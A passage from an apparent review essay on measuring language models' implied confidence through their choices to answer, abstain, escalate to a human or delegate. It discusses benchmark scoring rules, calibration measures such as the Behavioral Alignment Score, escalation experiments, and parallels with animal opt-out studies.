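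Wang and colleagues conclude that models can often estimate their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. The GPQA results support this better than the HLE results do. On GPQA, nine of the ten models had an expected calibration error of 0.26 or less. On HLE, the errors ran from 0.47 to 0.85, so most models' confidence was a poor guide to how often they were wrong. The main prompt also listed the score for abstaining but then told the model to provide its "best answer", which a model could reasonably have taken as an instruction to answer. But the results barely changed with a second prompt that told models to abstain if they were not confident enough.

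GPT-5-nano made much the same choices at a penalty of 0.1 as at a penalty of 100, although the confidence needed to justify answering rises from 9% to 99%. If its choices do not depend on this threshold, we cannot use them to infer whether its confidence is above or below it, so its answers at a penalty of 100 do not establish that it was far more confident than it claimed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's real estimate might fit its decisions better than the number it reports, and their data cannot rule this out.

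Telling a model the probability that its answer is correct can help show whether it is extremely confident or indifferent to the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, did this with 12 versions of four small open models, saved at different stages of training. Each model saw an answer it had given earlier, the probability that the answer was correct, and a scoring rule that set a threshold for answering. It then chose whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average was 0.037. The OLMo 3 models relied mainly on the supplied probability and still barely responded to the threshold, so overconfidence is a poor explanation of their choices. The evidence against overconfidence is weaker for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, which gave their own estimates about as much weight as the supplied probability.

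### Grading that rewards guessing

A model might rarely abstain because its developers have, in effect, selected it for guessing. The preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposed this explanation, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) develop it in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In the threshold formula, this makes b 1 and both c and d 0, so the threshold is 0, and a model with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average by answering than by abstaining.

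Developers compare models and training methods by these scores, so they tend to keep the ones that guess most successfully. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. HLE and GPQA normally give no credit for "I don't know" either, so models may already have had a habit of answering these kinds of question, however unsure they were, when RiskEval tested them.

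Kalai and colleagues illustrate the incentive with a simple method for reducing errors, in which a model answers a question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With GPT-5, this cut wrong answers on SimpleQA but lowered accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt included a penalty of 1 for errors, the method raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. The results were similar for Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The experiment supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage abstention, but it cannot show how much of the models' present behavior comes from past grading. Establishing that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

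Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to state the scoring rule in every question. The evaluator picks a confidence target t and sets the penalty at t/(1 − t), which makes the decision threshold equal to t. A target of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3, although the preprint lists 2, which does not match its formula. An evaluator can create the same incentive without penalties by giving 1 point for a correct answer, t points for abstaining and 0 for an error. They mostly use this version because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes of an equivalent rule that the incentive does not ensure that the model knows its chance of being right.

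### Tests of stated thresholds

Kalai and colleagues tried these rules on the same four models, with all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and targets of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The models abstained more as the target rose, so the flat response in RiskEval is not universal. Yet at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, which Kalai and colleagues describe as strong overconfidence. That description would be right if the models had adopted the payoffs, because they would then have answered only when more than 75% or 90% sure, and they were right less often than that. But a model with perfectly calibrated confidence would also score below zero if it guessed less but did not stop guessing entirely. Kalai and colleagues' own account of grading predicts that models will have this habit of guessing.

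Several differences might explain why these models responded and those in RiskEval did not. Six of the ten models in RiskEval were small or fast versions, whereas Kalai and colleagues used four leading reasoning models. SimpleQA tests recall of facts, while the RiskEval questions mostly require reasoning. RiskEval's prompts, unlike those used by Kalai and colleagues, gave only the penalty and left the model to work out the threshold. This difference may matter less than it seems, because Kalai and colleagues got similar results in a small trial that used penalties instead of abstention credit.

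A model can abstain more under a stated rule without following the rule. Moon used Kalai and colleagues' wording on the small open models and separately varied the target and whether the prompt included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At a target of 0.75, adding the line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line included, abstention barely changed (−0.8 percentage points) when the target rose from 0.5 to 0.9. Without it, abstention fell by 5.5 points, the opposite of what the rule requires.

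The extra line had an implausibly large effect on implied confidence. At a target of 0.75, the final version of Tulu 3 abstained on 4% of questions without the line and on 76% with it. An observer who assumed that the model followed the announced rule would infer confidence above 0.75 on 96% of the questions without the line and on 24% of the same questions with it. Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the target did. Permission to abstain, with no target, produced 55% abstention on average across the 12 versions, while two paraphrases of the full rule produced 35% and 10%.

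Moon also checked whether any fixed set of beliefs could explain the models' choices. A system whose confidence does not depend on the target should never decline a question at a low target and then answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, the models broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and one version broke it on 40%. With the line, their choices were nearly consistent, but only because they abstained on almost everything. OLMo 3 abstained on 97% of questions at a target of 0.5, which suggests that it gave almost every answer less than an even chance of being right. When it had to answer the questions it had consistently declined, it got 32% of them right. Poor knowledge alone does not seem to justify this much abstaining, because a calculation based on the models' own judgments of their answers could pick out many more worth giving.

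Moon's results come mainly from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, but eight others with up to 32 billion behaved similarly once the prompt contained the extra line. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded to the threshold when they were given the probability of being right, but their decisions about their own answers moved by only about 3 points as the target rose from 0.5 to 0.9. So a model may be able to apply a threshold to a probability it is given without applying it to its own confidence. Moon also cites an experiment in which GPT-4o made the opposite error, abstaining on 47% of questions when told to answer whenever it was at least 10% sure.

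Training can make a model's choices follow the target more consistently. Moon trained OLMo 3 to answer or abstain according to targets of 0.5 and 0.9, and it then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at an easier, unseen target of 0.3. A version trained on four targets did better, answering 64% at the trained target of 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at an unseen target of 0.75, with inconsistent choices on only 0.1% of questions. But when asked to keep its reply to a few words, it answered 93% of questions at 0.75, so even its threshold could be inferred only while the wording stayed the same.

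### Scoring confidence by the decisions it would support

When a model ignores the penalty, a researcher can ask for its confidence and use the answer to decide whether the model should abstain, as Wang and colleagues did to calculate the last column of their table. This measures how useful the stated confidence would be to someone who acted on it. It doesn't reveal the model's implied confidence, because the model doesn't choose whether to abstain.

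Such a measure should not reward exaggeration. A scoring rule is called proper if reporting one's actual belief gives the best expected score. Suppose a system correctly estimates that it has a 70% chance of being right. If its penalty were the gap between its report and the outcome, reporting 0.70 would give an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while reporting 1 would give 0.30, so the system would do best to claim certainty. The Brier score removes this incentive by squaring the gap. Reporting 0.70 then gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while reporting 1 still gives 0.30. As before, this assumes that the system chooses its report only to get the best expected score.

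In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) build a proper scoring rule directly from the choice between answering and abstaining. Their Behavioral Alignment Score is based on a hypothetical user who accepts the model's answer if its stated confidence is at least a threshold t. The user gains 1 from a correct answer, loses t/(1 − t) from a wrong one, and gets 0 by ignoring the model. Because users differ in how much risk they will take, the score averages over all t from 0 to 1 with equal weight.

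Only users with thresholds up to s accept the answer. If it is correct, each of them gains 1, so the average is s. If it is wrong, the average is the integral of −t/(1 − t) from 0 to s, which is s + ln(1 − s). For a system that is right with probability p, the expected score is therefore

s + (1 − p)ln(1 − s).

The derivative with respect to s is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is zero only when s = p, so an honest report is best. The table compares three reports by the system that is right 70% of the time.

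| Reported confidence | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Expected Behavioral Alignment Score (higher is better) | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.21 |

The Brier score penalizes the two errors equally, while the Behavioral Alignment Score penalizes the exaggeration almost three times as much as the understatement. It also differs from log loss, a common proper rule whose penalty is −ln(s) for a correct answer and −ln(1 − s) for a wrong one. Under log loss, a correct answer given with 1% confidence gets the same penalty as a wrong answer given with 99%. Under the Behavioral Alignment Score, the correct answer scores 0.01 and the wrong one scores about −3.6. A user who ignores a correct answer misses a benefit, but a user who trusts a wrong answer may be harmed.

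Wu and colleagues applied the score to the stated confidence of twelve models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, the models scored between 0.39 and 0.76. On SimpleQA all twelve scored below zero, from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o-mini, so averaged over the full range of thresholds, users would have done better to ignore the models. Scores varied most on AIME, a mathematics competition. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120b solved 75% of the problems and scored 0.57, while GPT-4o solved 12% and scored −5.06.

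More accurate models usually scored higher, but the score also distinguished models that were similar on other measures. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same accuracy and expected calibration error, yet Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26. Llama had more wrong answers with stated confidence close to 100%. The score and log loss ranked the models similarly, since both depend mainly on confident errors and these models were rarely underconfident.

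Because of this sensitivity to near-certain errors, the score depends partly on the convention used to cap confidence. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) points out that one such error can dominate a model's result. A wrong answer given with 100% confidence would incur an infinite loss, so Wu and colleagues treat anything above 99.99% as 99.99%, which limits the loss to about 8.2. A cap of 99.9999% would have raised that limit to about 12.8. Two models that are wrong equally often can score very differently if one tends to write "100%" and the other "95%".

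The way researchers ask for confidence also affects the score. When Wu and colleagues asked for three candidate answers with a probability for each, Llama's score on SimpleQA rose from −2.97 to −0.25, with little change in accuracy. They also corrected the stated confidence using a record of how often the model had been right at each level, which brought Llama's score to 0.02 and GPT-4o-mini's to 0.001. The correction removed the harm from exaggerated confidence, but a model that gets 9% of questions right is still of little use to someone who can ignore it.

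For GPT-oss-120b, 50 to 100 questions with known answers produced most of the improvement, but these questions came from the same benchmark as the test. Moon tried a similar correction across two sets of factual questions, using the probability that each model assigned to its own answer being true. When the correction was based on the test questions themselves, using the corrected confidence to decide when to answer resulted in answers to 46% of them at a target of 0.5 and 17% at 0.75, with positive scores at both. When the correction was based on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested on PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, using the corrected confidence at a target of 0.75 scored worse than always abstaining.

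## Escalating to a human, measured against a known accuracy

Changing the penalty for errors reveals little about a model's confidence if the model ignores the penalty. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) changed the chance of being right instead. They measured how often models escalated decisions to a human when the prompt stated how predictable that kind of case was, and how often the same models escalated on their own judgment when that figure was removed. The figure serves as a reference accuracy, so a general reluctance to escalate should cancel out if it is equally strong with and without the figure.

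### The task and the signal

The models predicted recorded human decisions, choosing between two outcomes each time. In the four main datasets, they predicted whether a guest would keep or cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowd-workers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A prediction was correct if it matched the record. The eight models were a smaller and a larger one from each of the Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families.

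Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model read about a case, explained its reasoning in one sentence and made a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction again and chose either to implement it or to escalate to a human. In most trials, the first prompt also contained a "signal", a sentence about how well a simple predictor did on similar cases. For example, the model might read that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans, so predicting approval for everyone in that group would be right 91% of the time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju call each such group a condition and sampled 250 cases from each.

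If escalating carries a penalty of 1, a mistake carries a penalty of R and a correct action carries none, the threshold formula gives 1 − 1/R, which is 75% when R is 4. This assumes that the human is always right, which is reasonable here because the human's decision defines the correct answer. If the human is right with probability q, the threshold falls to q − 1/R. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives this result for agents that can escalate partway through a task.

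A model with a threshold of 75% that overestimates its chance of being right by 10 points behaves just like a model with a threshold of 65% that estimates its chance accurately. The signal is meant to distinguish the two.

### From an escalation rate to a confidence

To infer the model's confidence, the researcher plots its escalation rate against the accuracy supplied in the signal. The researcher then measures the escalation rate with no signal and finds the accuracy where the curve has that same rate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju call the result "self-estimated accuracy". It is a form of implied confidence because the model never reports it.

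In an invented example, a model escalates 40% of cases when the supplied accuracy is 75%, and the rate falls steadily to 10% at 95%. When no accuracy is supplied, it escalates 25% of cases, the same rate as at a supplied accuracy of 85%, so its implied confidence is 85%. If it is right 75% of the time, it is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

A habit of implementing predictions doesn't necessarily change this result. If the habit lowers every escalation rate by 10 points, the curve runs from 30% down to 0% and the rate without a signal is 15%, so the implied confidence is still 85%.

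DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also estimated each model's threshold. They fitted a straight line to the model's escalation rates across all conditions and datasets, and found the accuracy at which the line crosses 50%. In the invented example, escalation falls by 1.5 points for each point of accuracy, so the line crosses 50% at an accuracy of about 68%.

### Thresholds and self-estimates

All eight models generally escalated less when the supplied accuracy was higher, but their thresholds differed greatly. The last column of the table gives the value of R at which each threshold would be best.

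| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of a mistake relative to escalating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

The prompts in these trials gave no costs, so a threshold between 50% and 100% is not necessarily a mistake. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would have a system that escalates far less readily, which it might not expect from two models of the same family. Size does not predict which model will be more cautious, since the larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model is less cautious.

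Implied confidence exceeded actual accuracy in 201 of the 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. The models' average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their average accuracies were all between 75% and 80%. Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 4 Maverick, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Small 24B were overconfident in 75% to 92% of conditions. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were underconfident in most conditions.

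Averages can hide large calibration errors. GPT-5-mini's self-estimates averaged 80% and its accuracy averaged 78%, but in individual conditions its self-estimate ranged from 38 points too low, on a group of loans, to 27 points too high, on a group of Wikipedia comments.

Self-estimates and thresholds were largely unrelated. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest average self-estimate, 97%, meaning that it escalated about as often without a signal as with one indicating 97% accuracy. It also had one of the highest thresholds, so on this measure it was both overconfident and very cautious. An observer who saw only how often it escalated would wrongly conclude that it doubted its own predictions. Correcting its overconfidence would make it escalate even more.

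### What a threshold above 100% means

An agent that compares costs as described cannot have a threshold above 100%. If it is certain to be right, acting costs nothing and escalating costs something, so it should always act. A threshold above 100% comes from extending a fitted straight line past the range of possible accuracies. Suppose a model escalates 80% of cases at an accuracy of 70%, and 60% of cases at 95%. The line through these points reaches 50% at an accuracy of 107.5%, which only means that the fitted escalation rate stays above 50% even at 100% accuracy.

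The model's real curve may drop steeply near 100%, where a line fitted mainly to lower accuracies would miss the drop. The model may also escalate for reasons unrelated to its chance of being wrong, such as training that favours human control. In that case no ratio of costs explains its choices, but we could still infer its confidence if those reasons had the same effect with and without the signal.

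However, a shallow curve makes the inferred confidence less precise. With 250 cases and an escalation rate of 25%, the standard error of the rate is about 2.7 points. On the curve in the invented example, this gives an error of 1.8 points in implied confidence. If escalation fell by only 0.3 points for each point of accuracy, the error in implied confidence would be 9 points, nearly as large as the overconfidence in the example.

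### Does the comparison hold?

In several of the real curves, escalation sometimes rose as the supplied accuracy rose, so one escalation rate can match more than one accuracy. Suppose the rate falls from 40% to 20% as accuracy goes from 70% to 80%, and then rises to 30% at 90%. A model that escalates 25% of cases without a signal could have an implied confidence of 77.5% or 85%. If its actual accuracy is 80%, it is underconfident by the first figure and overconfident by the second. Fitting a straight line would give a single answer, but it would treat the rise as noise. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju suggest that the rise could be noise, or that the models respond to something other than accuracy.

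The method also assumes that the model's threshold is the same with and without the signal. But the signal draws attention to possible error, which alone might make a model more cautious. Suppose the model in the first example is perfectly calibrated at 75%, and any mention of a success rate adds 15 points to its escalation rate. It will escalate 40% of cases when the signal gives 75% and 25% when there is no signal, so the method will still give a confidence of 85%. All of the model's apparent overconfidence would come from the wording of the prompt. Adding an irrelevant statistic to the prompts without a signal could test for this.

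Such effects of wording are plausible. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven open models could either answer a question or consult an expert. When consulting carried no penalty, five of the seven asked for help more often, by 0.7 to 23 percentage points, if the prompt said that the expert would reply after 0 seconds. The added sentence made no difference to the score.

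The model must also accept the supplied accuracy as its own chance of being right. It might not, because the simple predictor uses only one or two features of a case, while the model sees all of them. Suppose a model believes it is right 85% of the time, whether or not it is given a signal that accuracy is 75%. It will escalate equally often in both settings, and the method will put its confidence at 75%. If its actual accuracy is also 75%, the results will not show its overconfidence.

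Other experiments cast doubt on whether models take such figures at face value. You and colleagues raised the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95%, with no penalty for consulting the expert. A model that maximized its expected score would have asked for help 42 to 72 percentage points more often, depending on its confidence. The models' actual rates changed by between -4.3 and +5.6 points. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave models hints on four-choice questions, some from a predictor with a declared accuracy. A hint from a predictor that is right 25% of the time carries no information, and a hint from one that is never right rules out the suggested answer. The small Qwen and Gemma models they tested moved towards the suggested answer at both accuracies.

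In these two studies the stated accuracy was someone else's, while the models in *Act or Escalate?* were deciding whether to trust their own predictions. Those models did at least respond in the right direction, but that isn't enough to infer their confidence from the curve. If a model treated every supplied accuracy as 10 points higher than stated, its curve would still be smooth and falling, but the confidence inferred from it would be wrong.

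Because the model receives the signal before it makes a prediction, the signal can also change its accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used a fifth dataset, of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, only as a check. There, the signal raised Mixtral 8x7B's accuracy in predicting people's choices from 40% to 65%. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that outside evidence affects a model differently depending on how well it does alone, and can lower the accuracy of a model that already does well. Moon's experiment avoided this problem because the model answered before it was given the probability that its answer was correct.

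These objections do not all shift the estimates in the same direction, so they do not show that the models were well calibrated. But they make the ranking of models less reliable, since models may differ in how they react to the signal as well as in how confident they are. The finding that escalation rates vary widely at the same supplied accuracy is more reliable, because it requires no inference about confidence.

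### Instructions, reasoning and training

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to bring the models' thresholds to 75%. They told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, gave them more room to reason, or did both. The signal was present throughout. At this cost ratio, the best choice is to escalate when the supplied accuracy is below 75% and to act when it is above. The table gives the percentage of choices that were best.

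| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost instruction only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Without the cost instruction, the models could not have known the ratio, so those figures are not a fair test of their judgment. Qwen3.5-9B hardly responded to the instruction until it could reason at length. Reasoning without the instruction improved its predictions but also made it escalate less, so its choices were no better overall. GPT-5-mini made some use of the instruction even at its lowest reasoning setting, perhaps because that setting does not turn reasoning off completely.

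Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation before choosing worked much better. The model was trained to read the accuracy from the signal, subtract it from 100% to get the error rate, multiply that by the cost of a mistake, and escalate if the result exceeded 1. The training used three of the datasets, several wordings, and cost ratios from 2 to 50. The model then made the best choice in 98% to 100% of cases, including on the film dataset, which it had not seen in training.

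But this training taught the model a decision rule without improving its knowledge of itself. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the signal, the model followed the same steps with a made-up accuracy, typically 75% to 85% and usually too high. Its choices were still right about 84% of the time, mainly because the exact accuracy did not matter at most of the cost ratios. For example, if a mistake costs 20 times as much as escalating, the threshold is 95%, so a model escalates whether it puts its accuracy at 75% or 85%. At a ratio of 4, where the estimate did matter, only 48% to 68% of its choices were right.

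Better choices on average do not guarantee a stable threshold either. You and colleagues fine-tuned three models to decide when to consult the expert, which reduced the points lost through poor choices by 59% to 87%. But the models became less consistent across prompts in which consulting had the same expected score, with the paper's measure of inconsistency rising from 0.05–0.10 to 0.11–0.31. Such training might make a model serve its users better but make its confidence harder to infer.

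### Learning from outside when to escalate

A developer can also take the decision to escalate away from the model. Bachar, Levi and colleagues did this in *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) for content moderation, where a language model judges whether a post or video breaks a rule. They trained a second, much simpler model to predict from the first model's output whether its judgment was correct. When the predicted probability of a correct judgment fell below a cutoff, the case went to a human reviewer.

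The simple model's most useful input was the probability the language model assigned to each possible answer. It also used the language model's stated confidence and whether the language model had declared a case inconclusive, either because evidence was missing or because the rule did not cover it. Removing stated confidence raised costs by roughly 5% to 15%, so it contained information that the output probabilities did not. Bachar and colleagues left out step-by-step reasoning because it inflated confidence and harmed calibration, whereas in *Act or Escalate?* reasoning helped models apply a cost ratio to an accuracy they had been given.

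On OpenAI's English-language text moderation dataset, the combined predictor did better than any single measure for all seven language models tested. For GPT-4o-mini, it separated right judgments from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the best single measure, and sent 148 cases to reviewers instead of 331. Results were mixed on a dataset of videos in 12 languages. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.68.

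Bachar and colleagues report that the expected cost for GPT-4o-mini on the text dataset fell from $132 to $38, but this overstates the saving. Their formula adds the cost of every error that gets through and also subtracts the cost of every error a reviewer catches, so it counts the benefit of a catch twice. If each cost is counted once, their published figures give a total of about $120 for the combined predictor and over $200 for the best single measure. Trusting GPT-4o-mini every time would have cost $127. The combined predictor was therefore much better than the alternatives at choosing cases for review, but reviewing them saved little because a review cost about 64% as much as an error.

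The method needs a set of cases with known answers. The cutoff reflects the developer's costs, so the language model's own threshold can't be inferred from the escalation rate. The rate also doesn't show whether the language model is overconfident, because the simple model can correct for exaggerated reports without changing what the language model would choose to do.

Even a very crude outside predictor can separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones about as well as the model's own confidence does. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) describes one that mostly counts words such as "maybe", "wait" and "stuck" in the model's reasoning about its confidence. This predictor did about as well as the model's own confidence, or better, on three of six benchmarks. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for labelling online-shopping data that sends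 each item to a fast model, a reasoning model or a human. It sent 22% of test items to humans. The two models would have been right on only 40% and 34% of those items, compared with 75% to 80% of the rest.

You et al. had eight models answer trivia questions or request an answer from a larger model, and then had a fixed formula choose between the same two answers by comparing their expected scores. The formula earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. It did just as well when it used each model's average accuracy instead of its confidence on each question. The improvement therefore came from comparing expected scores correctly, and the models' poor choices are weak evidence that they misjudged their chances on particular questions.

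## Delegating and opting out

Animals cannot report how sure they are, so psychologists tested whether animals notice their own uncertainty by letting them decline hard trials. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted this design to language models by giving them a teammate who could answer in their place. The animal research is a useful starting point because its critics have spent decades identifying other reasons an animal might decline.

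### Animals that decline hard trials

In 1995, J. D. Smith and colleagues trained a dolphin to press one paddle after a tone of 2,100 Hz and another after any lower tone. The dolphin made more mistakes as the lower tones approached 2,100 Hz. The researchers then added a third paddle, which replaced the trial with an easy one. The dolphin seldom pressed it after the lowest tones, but pressed it more often as the tones approached 2,100 Hz.

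Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, tested memory instead of hearing. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then had to pick out the same picture. On some trials, after the wait but before the test appeared, the monkey could choose whether to take the test. A correct answer earned a favorite food, while declining earned a guaranteed but less appealing food. On other trials it had to take the test. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose than on those they had to take, which is what we would expect if they declined when their memory was weak.

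Kornell, Son and Terrace let monkeys bet on an answer before learning whether it was right. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes the memory version, in which a monkey saw six pictures and then had to find one of them among nine. A high bet earned a large reward for a correct answer and nothing for an error, and a low bet earned a small reward either way. The monkeys bet high more often after correct answers than after errors.

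Kumaran modeled his test of language models on a rodent experiment of this kind, in which the animal identifies an odor and then either waits for a delayed reward or leaves to start a new trial. The rodent experiment uses the choice to wait as the measure of confidence, whereas Kumaran measured confidence separately.

### Declining without self-monitoring

The dolphin may not have been monitoring its own uncertainty. Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, gives several simpler explanations. Tones near 2,100 Hz had earned fewer rewards, so the dolphin could have learned to press the third paddle after tones in that range, just as it had learned to use the other two. It could also have used its own hesitation as a cue to press the third paddle. Another explanation, which Hampton calls response competition, is that all three paddles were available at once,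 so the dolphin was more likely to press the third when it had little inclination to press either of the others.

Hampton distinguishes private information, which only the animal has, from public information, which anyone could observe. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to search your memory. If a friend asks whether you can answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, you can judge from your training, and your friend could judge about as well. The pitch of a tone, the animal's past rewards, and the visible difficulty of an exam question are all public in this sense.

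One way experimenters have tried to rule out the public explanations is to change the task and see whether the animal still declines the hard trials. Hampton's monkeys saw new pictures every day, and when he left out the picture they were supposed to remember, they overwhelmingly declined the test that followed. Kornell's monkeys transferred their betting from perceptual judgments to memory. Critics objected that extensive training on one test could teach an animal which trials to decline, so Templer and Hampton (2011) later used several transfer tests in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*.

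The other way is to change when the animal chooses. If it chooses before the test appears, the choice does not compete with an answer, and the animal has nothing to hesitate over yet. Betting after the answer also removes the competition, but the animal could still use its hesitation as a cue. Kornell and colleagues found that slow responses were more often wrong and more often followed by low bets. In *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*, six monkeys judged their memory accurately both before the test and during it.

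Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own cognitive processes, although no single method rules out every other explanation. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, disagree. They accept that the monkeys do more than repeat rewarded responses, but argue that a monkey can prefer to opt out of a hard trial just by foreseeing that neither answer is likely to be rewarded, without representing its own uncertainty. They cite an experiment in which people did an opt-out task modeled on the monkeys' and also rated their confidence in words. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated.

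This dispute matters less for implied confidence than for animal minds, because an estimate that an action will probably fail can guide a choice whether or not the agent is aware of it. The near-zero correlation is more relevant because it suggests that even in people, reported confidence and decisions to opt out may depend on different processes.

Carruthers and Williams also describe a case in which the odds of a lucky guess explain why monkeys failed to decline. Early experiments found that capuchins, unlike macaques, did not opt out sensibly. But a capuchin choosing between two answers would be right half the time by guessing. When a later experiment offered six alternatives, which reduced the chance of a lucky guess to below 20%, capuchins began to decline hard trials. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to the monkey, an error is worth -0.5 because of the delay that follows, and opting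 out is worth 0. The monkey should then answer only if its chance of being right is above 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. A capuchin that knows it is only guessing should therefore answer with two alternatives and decline with six. An observer who overestimated how much the monkey disliked the delay would call it overconfident in the first experiment.

Goldsmith and Koriat (2003), in *Dolphins on the witness stand?*, objected that animal research had paid too little attention to the difference between monitoring and control. Monitoring is judging how likely an answer is to be right, and control is deciding how to act on that judgment.

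### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory provides a way to measure how well an agent's choices track its likely errors separately from how readily it declines. Let H be the proportion of questions that a system answers among those it would get right, and F the proportion it answers among those it would get wrong. In perception experiments such as *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, H is the rate at which people report a stimulus that is present, and F the rate at which they report one that is absent. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity is

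d′ = z(H) − z(F),

and the criterion is

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

Sensitivity measures how well the system's choices to answer or decline separate questions it would get right from questions it would get wrong. It is zero when the system is equally likely to answer both kinds. A negative criterion means the system answers readily, and a positive one means it declines readily.

The table compares five invented systems, each of which would get half of its questions right if it answered them all.

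| System | Answers if it would be right | Answers if it would be wrong | d′ | c | Lowest chance at which it answers | Correlation between answering and being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to answer | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Balanced | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Quick to decline | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Answers nearly everything | 99.4% | 93.3% | 1 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
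| Answers at random | 69% | 69% | 0 | −0.5 | none | 0 |

In this theory, each question gives the system some evidence that it will be right, and the system answers when that evidence exceeds a cutoff, c. In the simplest version, the evidence follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on d′/2 for questions the system would get right and −d′/2 for those it would get wrong. If the system's overall success rate is s, the log-odds of success at the cutoff are logit(s) + d′c. Here s is 0.5, so logit(s) is 0, and the system that is quick to answer has a cutoff at log-odds of −0.5, or a 0.38 chance of success. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) fits a more general version to language models, in which the evidence can vary more for one group of questions than for the other.

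Only the criterion is relevant to overconfidence, because sensitivity, like AUROC, does not depend on the level of confidence. Suppose the system that is quick to answer could pass questions to a teammate who is right half the time. It should answer only when its own chance of being right exceeds 0.50, but it starts answering at 0.38. In the earlier formula, this makes B + h − log(w) equal to 0.5, but the criterion cannot show how much of that comes from bias (B), habit (h) or weight (w). The criterion also moves when the payoffs change, and *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) uses that movement to measure a model's response to risk.

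Fleming and Lau (2014) warn in *How to measure metacognition* that response biases distort correlations between confidence and accuracy. The first four systems are equally sensitive, but the one that answers nearly everything has a correlation of only 0.16 in the last column, because it rarely declines and so its choices vary little.

Sensitivity has practical value of its own. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), models whose confidence carried more information about correctness gained more accuracy when they answered only half the questions (rank correlation 0.80).

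### The Delegate Game

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model first receives the record of an earlier round of 50 questions. The record includes the model's own answers and shows which questions its teammate got right. The model then gets new questions from the same set, one at a time, and either answers each one or delegates it to the teammate. The goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible, so the model should answer when it is more likely than the teammate to be right. Ackerman constructs the record, so he can make the teammate as accurate as he likes.

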